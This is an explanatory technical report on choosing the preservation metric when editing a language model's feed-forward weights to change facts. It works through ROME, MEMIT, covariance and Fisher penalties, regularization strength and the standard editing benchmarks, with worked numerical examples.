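# Choosing the metric of unchanged behavior when editing neural network weights

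## What a weight edit is and what it should leave unchanged

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. A weight edit is a computed change to some of those weights after training. It aims to change one or a few behaviors and leave all others as they were. Most research on weight edits concerns large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most of the edits concern facts. After such an edit, the model should complete a certain sentence with a new name or date. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) lists removing unsafe behavior and adjusting a model's style as further uses.

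People edit weights mainly because retraining is expensive. A model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, while facts keep changing. Ikram and colleagues write that retraining from scratch is the cleanest remedy but also the slowest and most expensive. Their own editor makes 3,000 edits in six minutes on a single graphics processor, once some statistics about the model have been stored. In an early demonstration, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) wrote the results of the November 2022 US elections into a model that predated them.

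Storing new facts in a separate memory or add-on module updates a model without changing its weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) grant in *Moir* that this is safe by construction, but object that it slows the model down and cannot truly remove the old information.

### A layer as a memory

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, which most editing methods change, work on each token's vector separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by a first matrix, which makes it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, which returns it to its original length.

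Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that such a layer works as a memory. Each entry of the long middle vector measures how well the text so far matches some pattern. For each pattern, the second matrix holds a vector that pushes the prediction toward certain next words. To test this, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 patterns in a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing what the fragments had in common. The students found at least one recognizable regularity for every sampled pattern. For example, one entry in the thirteenth layer was high for texts that break off in the middle of a time range, such as opening hours.

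Editors use a coarser version of this picture, introduced along with the editor ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper treats the whole middle vector as a single key, k, and the second matrix, W, as mapping each key to a value, the vector Wk that the layer outputs. (Geva and colleagues use "key" differently, with a separate key for each entry of the middle vector.) The memory picture remains an interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one reading among others. The arithmetic of editing doesn't depend on it, because changing W changes the output for a given k whether or not W stores facts.

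### One edit from prompt to matrix

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates editing with a change of prime minister. Given the prompt "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", a model answers "Boris Johnson", and the editor wants it to answer "Keir Starmer". The ROME procedure would handle this request as follows.

The editor must first choose a layer and a token at which to intervene. Meng and colleagues looked for them by causal tracing. For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, they added noise to the subject's tokens to make the right answer less likely, then restored the model's internal vectors to their original values one at a time. Restoring one vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered almost half of the lost probability on average. Feed-forward layers contributed far more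 to this effect than attention did, so the edit goes into a middle feed-forward layer, at the token "Kingdom". However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where such tracing locates a fact and where editing succeeds, which makes this choice less secure.

The editor next computes the key by running the model on short random texts that all end in "United Kingdom" and averaging the chosen layer's middle vector at the last token. In LLaMA-3-8B this vector has 14,336 entries. The random texts don't mention prime ministers, so the key identifies the country rather than the question. The layer computes its contribution from much the same key when the question is about the country's capital or currency.

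The wanted value, v, is the layer output that would make the model output "Keir Starmer". The editor finds v by gradient descent while keeping the weights fixed. It replaces the layer's output at that token with a candidate vector, measures the probability of the new name, and adjusts the candidate to raise that probability. Because the same key serves other facts about the subject, ROME also penalizes candidates that change how the model would continue "United Kingdom is a". Without a constraint like this, an edit can change how the model represents the kind of thing the subject is. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. In one case they found, a model that placed Liberty Island in Scotland after an edit also described the island as a university campus.

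The residual, R = v − Wk, is the difference between the wanted value and the old weights' output. The edit is a matrix Δ, the same shape as W, that satisfies (W + Δ)k = v, or equivalently Δk = R. The editor adds Δ to W, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged.

That equation constrains what Δ does to only one key. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the second matrix of a layer has about 4.2 million entries, and a single edit imposes 1,024 equations on them, so a vast number of different matrices would encode the new prime minister equally well. They differ in how they affect the model's other inputs. W multiplies the middle vector of every token the model reads or writes, including those in recipes, computer code and arithmetic, which have nothing to do with British politics.

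### One update or many

Most users want more than one edit. In batch editing, the editor computes one update that satisfies all the requests together. In sequential editing, requests arrive over time, and each update modifies the model produced by the previous one. The two are often combined. For example, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits in 20 sequential batches of 100 in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

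Sequential editing is harder because every round has to protect the earlier edits as well as the original model, and small disturbances add up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues put 10,000 facts into the model GPT-J with their batch editor MEMIT, and 96.7% of them came out as the top answer. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave 21.0%, below the unedited model's 26.4%. MEMIT also spreads each change over six layers while ROME uses one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a run in which MEMIT, too, was applied sequentially, to 2,000 facts in GPT-J, and answers about neighboring facts got steadily worse. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, found that editors do considerably better over 2,000 sequential edits if each update also takes account of the keys of all earlier ones.

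### The two benchmarks and the three scores

Most experiments take their edits from two collections, CounterFact and ZsRE. Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records gives a false fact to write into the model. The facts are false so that the model gives them a low probability at the start, and a high probability afterwards must then come from the edit. ZsRE's answers are true. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced its questions as a way to extract facts from text, and editing researchers later adopted them. The ROME paper prints a sample record from each collection.

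| | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" |
| New answer | Glasgow (in reality Ankara) | 1958 |
| Paraphrase | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" |
| Prompt that should keep its answer | "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in" (Ankara) | "When did the wave hill walk off end" (16 August 1975) |

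Each kind of prompt yields a score. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the edited prompt. Generalization is the share that succeed on paraphrases. Specificity, which some papers call locality or neighborhood success, is the share of related prompts on which the model still gives the answer it should. To test specificity, each CounterFact record has ten prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true, in this case other institutions in Ankara. An edit is likely to spill over to these subjects because they are close to the edited one. ZsRE tests specificity with a randomly chosen question instead.

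An editing method can score very well on efficacy and badly on specificity. When Meng, Bau and colleagues edited GPT-J by ordinary fine-tuning, training one layer further on the new fact, efficacy reached 100%. But specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3%, because the model now gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one for most of the neighbors too.

Papers also grade the answers by different rules. The original CounterFact rule compares two probabilities, so the edit counts as a success if Glasgow has become more likely than Ankara. The stricter rule, usual on ZsRE and used for both collections in the *BetaEdit* paper, requires the right answer to be the most likely one. The choice of rule greatly affects the score. Before any edit, Suresh and Hariharan measured a CounterFact specificity of 89% for LLaMA-3-8B under the first rule, while the *BetaEdit* paper gives about 15%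 for an unedited Qwen3 model under the second. The models differ, but not by enough to explain this gap. A specificity score therefore means little without the same model's score under the same rule before the edit.

All three scores concern short factual prompts. To find out whether an edit has damaged anything else, researchers run general tests on the edited model:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, for knowledge;
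- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems that take several steps;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks, graded by running the code;
- IFEval, requests with checkable conditions (a word limit, say), for instruction following.

Edits can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks while barely changing others, so a single benchmark can miss the damage. In an experiment by Ikram and colleagues, 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by plain fine-tuning barely changed its MMLU score, from 69.5 to 69.3, but lowered its GSM8K score from 73.5 to 50.0 and its IFEval score from 69.3 to 45.0.

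### What "everything else" can mean in practice

Nobody can check that a model has stayed the same on every input, because the possible texts are unlimited. An editor has to substitute something smaller for "everything else", which takes two decisions.

Weight editing involves choosing a preservation set, the inputs on which the editor tries to keep the model's behavior unchanged. ROME's is a random sample of Wikipedia articles from a May 2020 snapshot. Meng, Bau and colleagues ran these articles through the model and recorded 100,000 keys, from ordinary words as well as names. MEMIT uses the same kind of sample because the keys that matter are those the model met in training. Since the training process is opaque, MEMIT assumes that a random sample of inputs can represent them.

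The other is the choice of a preservation metric, a rule that measures how much a given Δ changes behavior. The editor then looks for a Δ that installs the new fact and keeps this measure low. Three such metrics recur in the literature (the next section gives their formulas). The isotropic penalty depends only on the size of the weight change, not on its direction or on which inputs use that direction. The covariance metric measures how far the change moves the layer's output on the inputs in the preservation set. The Fisher metric measures how far the change moves the model's predicted probabilities.

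Ikram and colleagues define the problem with a data set that stands for the model's capabilities and, as a separate choice, a distance measured on it. Kwon and colleagues treat these as one choice, because in the editors they study the sampled text supplies all the numbers in the metric. They think the field has worked hard on how to preserve and has hardly asked "what exactly should be preserved?" Both descriptions are correct, but separating the choices helps in tracing a side effect to its cause. Suppose an edit alters a layer's output on Wikipedia text in a way that the later layers cancel out. The covariance metric penalizes this change, while the Fisher metric hardly registers it. Suppose another edit disturbs only keys that occur in computer code, and the preservation set is still Wikipedia. Both metrics give this edit a penalty near zero, and the cause is the choice of data set. The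 isotropic penalty uses no preservation set, so it would depend only on the size of each edit.

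## How a regularizer chooses one edit among many that fit

For a batch of edits, the equation Δk = R becomes ΔK = R. Each column of K is the key of one edit, and the matching column of R is that edit's residual. For a batch of 100 edits with independent keys in LLaMA-3-8B, each row of Δ has 14,336 entries and must satisfy 100 equations, which leaves 14,236 directions free. If Δ satisfies the equations, so does Δ + N for every matrix N with NK = 0.

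Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, which means working back from measurements to whatever produced them. The problem is underdetermined when there are fewer equations than unknowns. Dashti and Stuart (2013), in *The Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems*, ask what "solution" can sensibly mean when many candidates fit. Seismologists met this difficulty early, because a finite number of earthquake records can't determine the Earth's interior at every point. Zaroli (2021), in *SOLA tomography in a nutshell*, starts from a 1967 remark by the geophysicists Backus and Gilbert that the set of Earth models matching a given set of measurements is "either empty or infinite dimensional".

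In weight editing, infinitely many choices of Δ usually satisfy the requested edits. But if a batch contains two facts about the same subject, both edits have the same key, and no Δ can satisfy both if they require different outputs.

A seismologist's model is better the closer it comes to the real Earth, but an edit that updates a country's prime minister has no true Δ to approximate, so exact solutions differ only in their side effects. A seismologist can also decline to estimate what the data don't determine, while an editor has to put one complete matrix into the network.

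### What the request settles about other inputs

Al-Attar (2021), in *Linear inference problems with deterministic constraints*, distinguishes reconstructing the whole unknown from finding a few numbers that depend on it. For side effects, the relevant quantity is Δx, the change in the layer's output when some other vector x enters the layer. Al-Attar generalizes a theorem by Backus, under which the measurements determine such a quantity only if it is a combination of those measurements. For an edit, this means that x has to be a weighted sum of the edited keys. If x = 2k, for example, Δx is twice the residual whichever solution the editor picks. If x points even slightly outside the span of the edited keys, there are exact solutions for every possible value of Δx, including zero and very large ones, so the request about the United Kingdom doesn't limit what happens to France.

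Some further constraint is therefore necessary, but an example of Al-Attar's shows that not every constraint helps. The goal is to estimate the strength of one wave pattern in a continuous function on a globe from the function's values at 250 points. Those values are compatible with any strength. Even with a limit on how large the function can get anywhere, the data don't narrow the range of possible strengths, because the function can spike to the right value at each point and vary freely within the limit elsewhere. Al-Attar expects a limit on the function's slopes to work better, since it would rule out the spikes. An edit has finitely many unknowns, so this argument doesn't fully carry over, but the usefulness of a limit still depends on the quantity it limits.

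### The penalty and its reading as a prior

The standard way to pick one solution is Tikhonov regularization. It looks for the Δ that minimizes

‖ΔK − R‖² + λ · cost(Δ),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The first term measures how far the edit misses its targets. The cost is the preservation metric, and the number λ, the regularization strength, sets how much it counts. In the general form that *Sensor Informativeness, Identifiability, and Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025) applies to monitoring structures with sensors, the cost is ‖D(m − m₀)‖². Here m is the unknown, m₀ is a reference point, and the matrix D determines how heavily each kind of departure from m₀ counts. In weight editing the reference point is the old weights, so m − m₀ is the edit itself.

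The three metrics from the previous section are three choices of this cost:

- isotropic: ‖Δ‖²;
- covariance: tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix;
- Fisher: δᵀFδ, where δ lists all the entries of Δ in one long vector.

The covariance penalty tr(ΔCΔᵀ) is the average squared change in the layer's output over the preservation set. For one key k in that set, the squared change is ‖Δk‖² = tr(ΔkkᵀΔᵀ). Averaging over all the keys replaces kkᵀ with its average, C.

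Tikhonov regularization also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the wanted outputs are measurements of ΔK with Gaussian noise of variance σ², and Δ has a Gaussian prior centered on zero, with density proportional to exp(−τ · cost(Δ)/2). By Bayes' rule, the most probable Δ given the request (the maximum a posteriori estimate) is the one that minimizes the Tikhonov objective with λ = σ²τ. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) express λ as the noise variance divided by the prior variance. A large λ thus corresponds to noisy targets or to a strong prior expectation that the weights change little.

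Such a prior makes large changes probable in directions where the penalty is low. For the covariance metric, these are the directions that the preservation set hardly uses, while Δ must be small along those it uses heavily. The prior is in effect a distribution over updates presumed harmless. Dashti and Stuart describe the prior in underdetermined problems as attaching weights to the many solutions that explain the data. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) shows that with a uniform prior, only the fit term remains. For an edit, this would leave all the exact solutions tied.

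In a footnote, *Regularization of Inverse Problems* calls it a "Bayesian crime" to choose a prior only because it leads to Tikhonov's formula. This criticism applies to most weight editors, because their designers chose a quadratic cost for its quickly computed formula, and that cost implies a Gaussian prior. Stuart (2010), in *Inverse problems*, gives a better reason to use Bayesian language, which is that it makes modeling questions explicit. For a weight editor, the question is whether random updates drawn from the implied prior would leave the model's behavior unchanged. One could test this by drawing some updates and running the benchmarks.

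### The cheapest exact edit

Suppose for now that the edit has to hit its targets exactly, so that ΔK = R is a strict condition and the editor minimizes the cost alone. A general enough cost for most of this report's editors uses two matrices:

cost(Δ) = tr(GΔAΔᵀ).

The input-side matrix A weights the directions of the vectors entering the layer, and the output-side matrix G weights the directions of the vectors leaving it. The penalty is isotropic when both matrices are the identity, and it is the covariance metric when A = C and G is the identity. The K-FAC approximation to Fisher information also has this form. Its A is again the average of kkᵀ, and G is the average outer product of the output gradients, which measure how much the model's prediction responds to each direction of the layer's output.

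Kwon and colleagues derive the cheapest exact edit with Lagrange multipliers. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2GΔA, has to equal ΛKᵀ for some matrix Λ that enforces the condition. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = ½G⁻¹ΛKᵀA⁻¹.

Putting this into ΔK = R gives ½G⁻¹Λ(KᵀA⁻¹K) = R, and so ½G⁻¹Λ = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹. The block ½G⁻¹Λ is all that was unknown in the formula for Δ, which becomes

Δ = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀA⁻¹.

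A second proof in the same paper makes it clearer why no other exact edit has a smaller penalty than Δ. Any other exact edit has the form Δ + N with NK = 0. When its penalty is expanded, the cross term between Δ and N contains NK and vanishes. The total is therefore the penalty of Δ plus the penalty of N, as in Pythagoras' theorem with the penalty as squared length.

G no longer appears in the solution, but it still affects whether the solution is unique. If G gives zero weight to some output direction, the editor can add changes in that direction without increasing the penalty, as long as the outputs for the edited keys stay the same. Many edits then tie for the smallest penalty. Kwon and colleagues call the solution unique in their main text even for such a G, but in the appendix they restrict the claim to a G that gives every output direction some weight.

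### How an edit leaks to other inputs

For a single edit with key k and residual r, the formula reduces to Δ = r kᵀA⁻¹ / (kᵀA⁻¹k). Multiplying it by another input x gives the leakage:

Δx = r · (kᵀA⁻¹x) / (kᵀA⁻¹k).

The fraction on the right is a single number, so the edit adds a multiple of the same vector r for every input x. The multiple is 1 at the edited key, as required. If it is 0.3 for the key of "France", then whenever the model reads that name, the layer adds three tenths of the change meant to turn "Boris Johnson" into "Keir Starmer". The multiple can also be negative, or larger than 1 if x is a long vector.

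A determines which inputs count as similar to the edited one. If A is the identity, the fraction is (k · x)/(k · k), which is ordinary geometric overlap. If A = C, C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common in the preservation set and more weight to rare ones. An edit at one key then hardly changes the output for keys that overlap with it mainly in common directions, but strongly changes the output for keys that share a rare direction with it.

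In the Bayesian reading, Δ has the Gaussian prior corresponding to this regularizer, and the leakage formula gives the expected change at x given that the change at k is r. Statisticians use the same calculation to predict one correlated quantity from another.

The leakage fraction has a close counterpart in seismology, which Zaroli calls the averaging kernel. Seismic data can't determine the wave speed at a single point 321 km below Paris, but they can determine a weighted average over a region around that point. The averaging kernel is the map of the weights. Backus and Gilbert choose the kernel to minimize its squared spread away from the point while keeping its total at one. They also trade some of that sharpness for less noise. The covariance edit solves a problem of the same form. It minimizes the average squared leakage fraction over the preservation set while holding the fraction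 at the edited key to one.

### Why the output-side matrix cancels, and when it stays

We can also see why G cancels without using multipliers. In output coordinates that make G diagonal, the cost is a sum with one term per coordinate, and each term is a positive weight from G times a cost that depends only on that coordinate's row of Δ. The exact condition also splits by coordinate, since it fixes the output change in each one separately. Each row of Δ therefore has its own minimization problem, and multiplying that problem's objective by a positive weight doesn't change which row minimizes it.

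Kwon and colleagues conclude from this result, their Proposition 1, that the text sample affects the update only through C for the editors they study. Their experiments therefore vary the text and keep the editor fixed. The proposition also implies that an exact editor that estimates K-FAC's output-gradient matrix will compute the same update as one that uses only the covariance. This holds only under three conditions.

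**G generally cancels only if the fit is exact.** If the editor instead minimizes ‖ΔK − R‖² + λ tr(GΔAΔᵀ), the regularization strength in each output coordinate is λ times that coordinate's weight in G, so coordinates with large weights receive less of the requested change. For example, if a single edit has kᵀA⁻¹k = 1, λ = 1 and a residual of (1, 1), and G gives the two outputs weights of 0.1 and 10, the layer's output changes by about (0.91, 0.09), quite a different direction from the residual. G would cancel again if the editor also used it to weight the errors in the first term.

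Only C matters for MEMIT, as the proposition concludes, but the reason is not that G cancels. MEMIT fits its targets softly. Kwon and colleagues show that its formula approaches the exact one as λ goes to zero (with no earlier edits to protect), but they set λ to 15,000 in their runs. At that setting, G is absent from MEMIT's update because the objective never contained it.

**The weighting has to factor into rows and columns.** *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the change to each weight separately. The total penalty is ΣFᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ², where Fᵢⱼ estimates how much the weight in row i and column j matters to the model's predictions. If every Fᵢⱼ were a row number times a column number, the row numbers would cancel as before, but there is no reason to expect measured importances to follow that pattern. When they don't, each row i has its own diagonal matrix Dᵢ, with entries Fᵢⱼ,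 and the exact edit with the lowest penalty has rows rᵢkᵀDᵢ⁻¹ / (kᵀDᵢ⁻¹k). The edit may then leak into one output coordinate mostly on inputs about France and into another mostly on computer code. The leaked change is no longer a multiple of r, so a single similarity score between inputs can't describe it.

**The request has to fix the layer's whole output.** A user wants the model to answer "Keir Starmer", and many outputs of the edited layer would produce that answer. To first order, the requirement on the final answer has the form Jr = s, where J describes how the layer's output affects the answer and has far fewer rows than r has entries. Among exact edits for a given r, the smallest value of the regularizer is rᵀGr / (kᵀA⁻¹k). An editor that is free to choose r will therefore pick the one that minimizes rᵀGr subject to Jr = s, so this time the choice depends on G. ROME and MEMIT avoid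 the issue by finding the target value in a separate step before they compute Δ. That step can still favor some output directions over others, for instance through ROME's penalty against essence drift.

### Two inputs, one output, three edits

In a layer with two inputs and one output, an edit is a pair of numbers, Δ = (a, b). If the output for the edited key k = (1, 1) should rise by r = 1, every pair with a + b = 1 is an exact edit.

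Let the covariance matrix be C = diag(100, 1) and the Fisher matrix be F = diag(1, 100). A preservation set with this C could contain eight inputs (10.6, 0) for every input (0, 3), so the first coordinate belongs to common, strongly activated inputs and the second to rarer, weaker ones. F differs from C because the model's final output is much more sensitive to this layer on the rarer inputs. A squared change of 1 in the layer's output produces a squared change of 0.01 in the final output on the common inputs and 100 on the rare ones. These numbers are more extreme than one would expect in practice, to keep the arithmetic simple.

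With a single output, there is effectively no output-side matrix. The three edits come from setting A in the formula to the identity, to C and to F. For the covariance edit, C⁻¹k = (0.01, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.01, so Δ = (0.01, 1)/1.01, or about (0.01, 0.99).

| Edit | Δ | Cost under C | Cost under F | Change on x = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | (0.5, 0.5) | 25.25 | 25.25 | 1.5 |
| Covariance | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 98 | 2.97 |
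| Fisher | (0.99, 0.01) | 98 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

All three edits make the requested change, so they have the same efficacy. Under each weighted metric, the edit chosen to minimize that metric's penalty has the lowest possible penalty, and the edit chosen with the other weighted metric has a penalty about a hundred times higher. This has to happen whenever the metrics differ enough, because each edit is optimal under the metric used to choose it. A low value of the penalty an editor minimizes is therefore no evidence that the edit was harmless. The isotropic edit comes second under both weighted metrics, and an engineer who didn't know which of the two to use might reasonably prefer it.

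On the rare input (0, 3), the covariance edit changes the layer's output by 2.97, almost three times the requested change at the edited key. This is hard to see in the average over the preservation set, because only one input in nine is of that type and the outputs on the other eight barely change. The Fisher edit doesn't change the layer's output on the rare input, but shifts it by about 10.5 on the common inputs. Given the sensitivities above, that shift should change the final output by only about 1, compared with roughly 30 for the covariance edit on the rare input.

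On these numbers, the Fisher edit looks much better at preserving predictions. But this advantage depends on the sensitivity staying at 0.01 while the layer's output moves by 10.5, and Fisher information describes only small changes. If the later layers are more sensitive to large shifts than to small ones, the Fisher edit could damage predictions on the most common inputs.

K-FAC can miss a correlation between sensitivity and input type because it averages the sensitivities separately from the inputs. In this example, the average sensitivity is about 11.1, so K-FAC estimates F as 11.1 × diag(100, 1). This is a multiple of C, so it gives the same edit as the covariance. The true F has its largest entry where C has its smallest because sensitivity varies with input type.

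### Soft penalties, hard constraints and the strength

An editor can treat either writing the new facts or preserving old behavior as a strict condition. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sort existing methods by this choice in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*. ROME writes the new fact exactly and, subject to that, minimizes the disturbance to other keys. AlphaEdit, which confines its updates to a null space, makes preservation strict and fits the new facts as well as it can. Their own editor, RLSEdit, makes neither strict. It minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on all edits so far, the isotropic distance from the original weights, and the change in output on a preservation set. As the coefficient on the last term goes to infinity, preservation becomes a strict condition.

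In the two-input example, a strict ban on changing the output for (1, 0) forces the edit (0, 1), which changes the output on (0, 3) by 3. The soft covariance metric already gave a change of 2.97, so the ban makes little difference. A ban on both coordinates would rule out the edit. The same conflict arises in a real layer when the edited key lies mostly inside the protected directions. An exact edit can then use only the small part of the key outside them, and Δ grows as that part shrinks.

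With soft fitting, the strength λ determines how much of the wanted change arrives. Liu and colleagues, whose paper supplied the prime minister example, give a formula for a single edit under the covariance metric. The change in output at the edited key is

Δk = r · E/(1 + E), with E = kᵀC⁻¹k/λ.

E is the editability of the request. When E = 1, the edit achieves half of the requested change, and when E = 9, it achieves nine tenths. Keys that point in directions rare in the preservation set have a high E, so they are easy to edit.

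For a single edit, the soft solution is the exact one multiplied by this fraction. In the two-input example, a strength of 0.1 produces 91% of the change at k and shifts the output on (0, 3) by 2.70. A strength of 10 produces 9% of the change and shifts that output by 0.27. The ratio of side effect to intended effect is the same in both cases because only the metric can change it. An editor with a high strength may therefore score well on specificity only because its edits are small.

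The right strength varies a lot between editors and models. The usual values are 10 for AlphaEdit and 15,000 for MEMIT, but they are on different scales because AlphaEdit's E doesn't contain C⁻¹. Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 CounterFact edits at a strength of 15,000 and found it too high for LLaMA-3-8B, where many edits failed, and too low for GPT-J, where answers about other subjects got worse. They propose fixing E instead and calculating the strength for each key. They tested E = 1.25, which delivers 56% of the wanted change, over 10,000 sequential edits to GPT-J. The efficacy of HSE, a covariance-based editor, rose from 26.7% to 78.1%, while AlphaEdit's rose only from 83.7% to 84.1%. Evidently a model can often give the new answer without receiving the full change.

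AlphaEdit is still sensitive to the strength of its regularizer. Yang and colleagues varied the strength from 0.00001 to 10 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct while holding the null-space projection fixed. At the low end, the updates became unstable and performance collapsed. Raising the strength greatly improved efficacy, generalization and specificity together. In the formula above, a higher strength always weakens a single edit, so this joint improvement can't happen with one edit, though it can when many edits interact.

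Suppose an edit should leave the output unchanged on the key (1, 0) and raise it by 1 on the key (1, 0.01), which points in almost the same direction. The only exact edit is (0, 100), which would badly distort the output for any other input with a sizable second coordinate. An isotropic penalty with a strength of just 0.01 gives about (0.5, 0.5). This edit is more than a hundred times smaller, but it raises the output by about 0.5 on both keys and so satisfies neither request. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* explains the general effect through the condition number, which measures how much a small error in the data can grow in the solution. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix keeps that number down. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for E doesn't extend to batches in which requests conflict like this.

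Wang and colleagues prove limits for long runs of edits with RLSEdit. The total change in output on the preservation set can't exceed the sum of the residuals of all the edits divided by a number that grows with the weight on preservation. A heavier weight lowers this limit, but every further edit raises it. They report that over 10,000 edits, RLSEdit keeps the error on the current edit, the distance from the original weights and the change on the preservation set lower than MEMIT and AlphaEdit do. RLSEdit minimizes a weighted sum of almost exactly these quantities, so this result is better evidence that the optimization works than that side effects are small. Their tests on reasoning and programming problems, which don't appear in the objective, are better evidence about side effects.

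## ROME and MEMIT: weighting change by how common the input is

The covariance metric came into model editing from image generation. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues wanted to change a rule inside an image-generating network so that every horse would wear a hat or every church tower would end in a treetop. Their initial objective was to make the edited network match a few hand-altered example images while keeping its outputs on random inputs as close as possible to those of the original network.

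Optimizing this objective over all the weights didn't work well, because the network could memorize the examples without applying the rule anywhere else. Bau and colleagues therefore edited only one layer and compared old and new behavior at that layer's output instead of in the final image. Later editing methods use the same shortcut. It turns the problem into linear algebra, but it doesn't account for what the later layers do with the output.

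ROME treats the layer as a memory that maps keys to values. If a new key k were at right angles to every old key, adding vkᵀ to the matrix would store the value v and leave the old values intact. Real keys overlap, so ROME stores the new value exactly and minimizes the squared error on the old ones. The solution adds a matrix of the form Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ is a vector and C is the uncentered covariance of the old keys. The new value affects only Λ, not the direction C⁻¹k, and an editor can compute C once and reuse it.

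Bau and colleagues tested edits meant to turn church domes into spires in 10,000 generated images. When they restricted the edit to directions of this kind, 92% of the dome pixels changed, and the rest of the picture changed by 0.02 on a scale of perceptual difference. When they optimized the same layer without the restriction, 81% of the dome pixels changed, and the rest of the picture changed by 0.29. Restricting the direction clearly helps, but it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from C, because they didn't try restricting the edit to the plain direction k.

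### The two language-model updates

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) traces how the technique spread from image generators to networks that classify their inputs. ROME brought it to language models in 2022. The second matrix of a feed-forward layer is purely linear, so the constrained problem has an exact solution, which is the cheapest exact edit with A = C:

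Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This worked well for single edits. Meng and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, each to a fresh copy, and measured a specificity of 78.9%, not far below the unedited model's 83.0%. In one example, they edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as Pierre Curie's field. After the ROME edit, the model described Curie as a physician and still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. Two competing editing methods changed Millikan's field to medicine as well. However, 15 volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, a difference that did not show up in the automatic scores.

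ROME's scores fell once Meng and colleagues applied 32 or more edits in a row. MEMIT handles many edits at once by giving up exactness. Let K₀ hold the old keys and V₀ their values, and let K and V hold the new ones. MEMIT assumes that training left W at the least-squares optimum for the old pairs, so that WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. The edited matrix should be the optimum for old and new pairs together:

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ.

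Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, with R = V − WK. Nobody has a list of the keys a layer stored during training, so MEMIT replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with λC and obtains

Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats this derivation for models that generate text by filling in masked words, where inaccessible keys are also an obstacle.

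The assumption about training is doubtful, but the formula doesn't depend on it. If the editor takes the layer's current outputs WK₀ as the values to preserve, the first equation holds automatically. For n old keys, K₀K₀ᵀ equals nC, so λ stands for the number of old keys. The usual λ of 15,000 treats the layer as if it held 15,000 old keys, each counting as much as one new key. In a batch of 10,000 edits, the new keys then make up 40% of the total.

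MEMIT edits six layers in GPT-J. The lowest layer makes a sixth of the needed change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer makes all the rest. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, GPT-J had an efficacy of 98.9%, and its specificity had dropped from 83.5% to 73.7%.

### What C measures

Both editors penalize an edit by its expected squared effect on the layer's output over the sampled Wikipedia text. Every token in the sample counts equally, so common inputs get the most weight. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a certain kind of input. An edit that shifts the layer's output by 100 on those tokens, and by nothing elsewhere, gets the same penalty as an edit that shifts it by 1 on every token.

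C records how strongly the text's keys lie along each direction, though, rather than recording individual inputs. A rare input is therefore well protected from the edit if its key lies along directions that are common in ordinary text, but has little protection if those directions are rare.

Liu and colleagues measured how unevenly text uses these directions. They ran 100,000 Wikipedia sentences through LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-J and collected about 40 million keys from layer 8 of each model. The top 1% of singular values, which measure activity along the main directions, made up over 23% of the total. The paper attributes this figure to the matrix of keys, whose squared singular values are proportional to the eigenvalues of C. But its own breakdown of the squared values for LLaMA-3-8B leaves less than a tenth of the unsquared total for the top 1%, so the 23% probably describes C itself. The breakdown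 gives the number of directions needed to reach each share of C's total:

| Share of the total | LLaMA-3-8B (14,336 directions) | GPT-J (16,384 directions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 1 |
| 30% | 375 | 9 |
| 50% | 1,472 | 639 |
| 90% | 9,104 | 9,773 |
| 95% | 11,314 | 12,453 |

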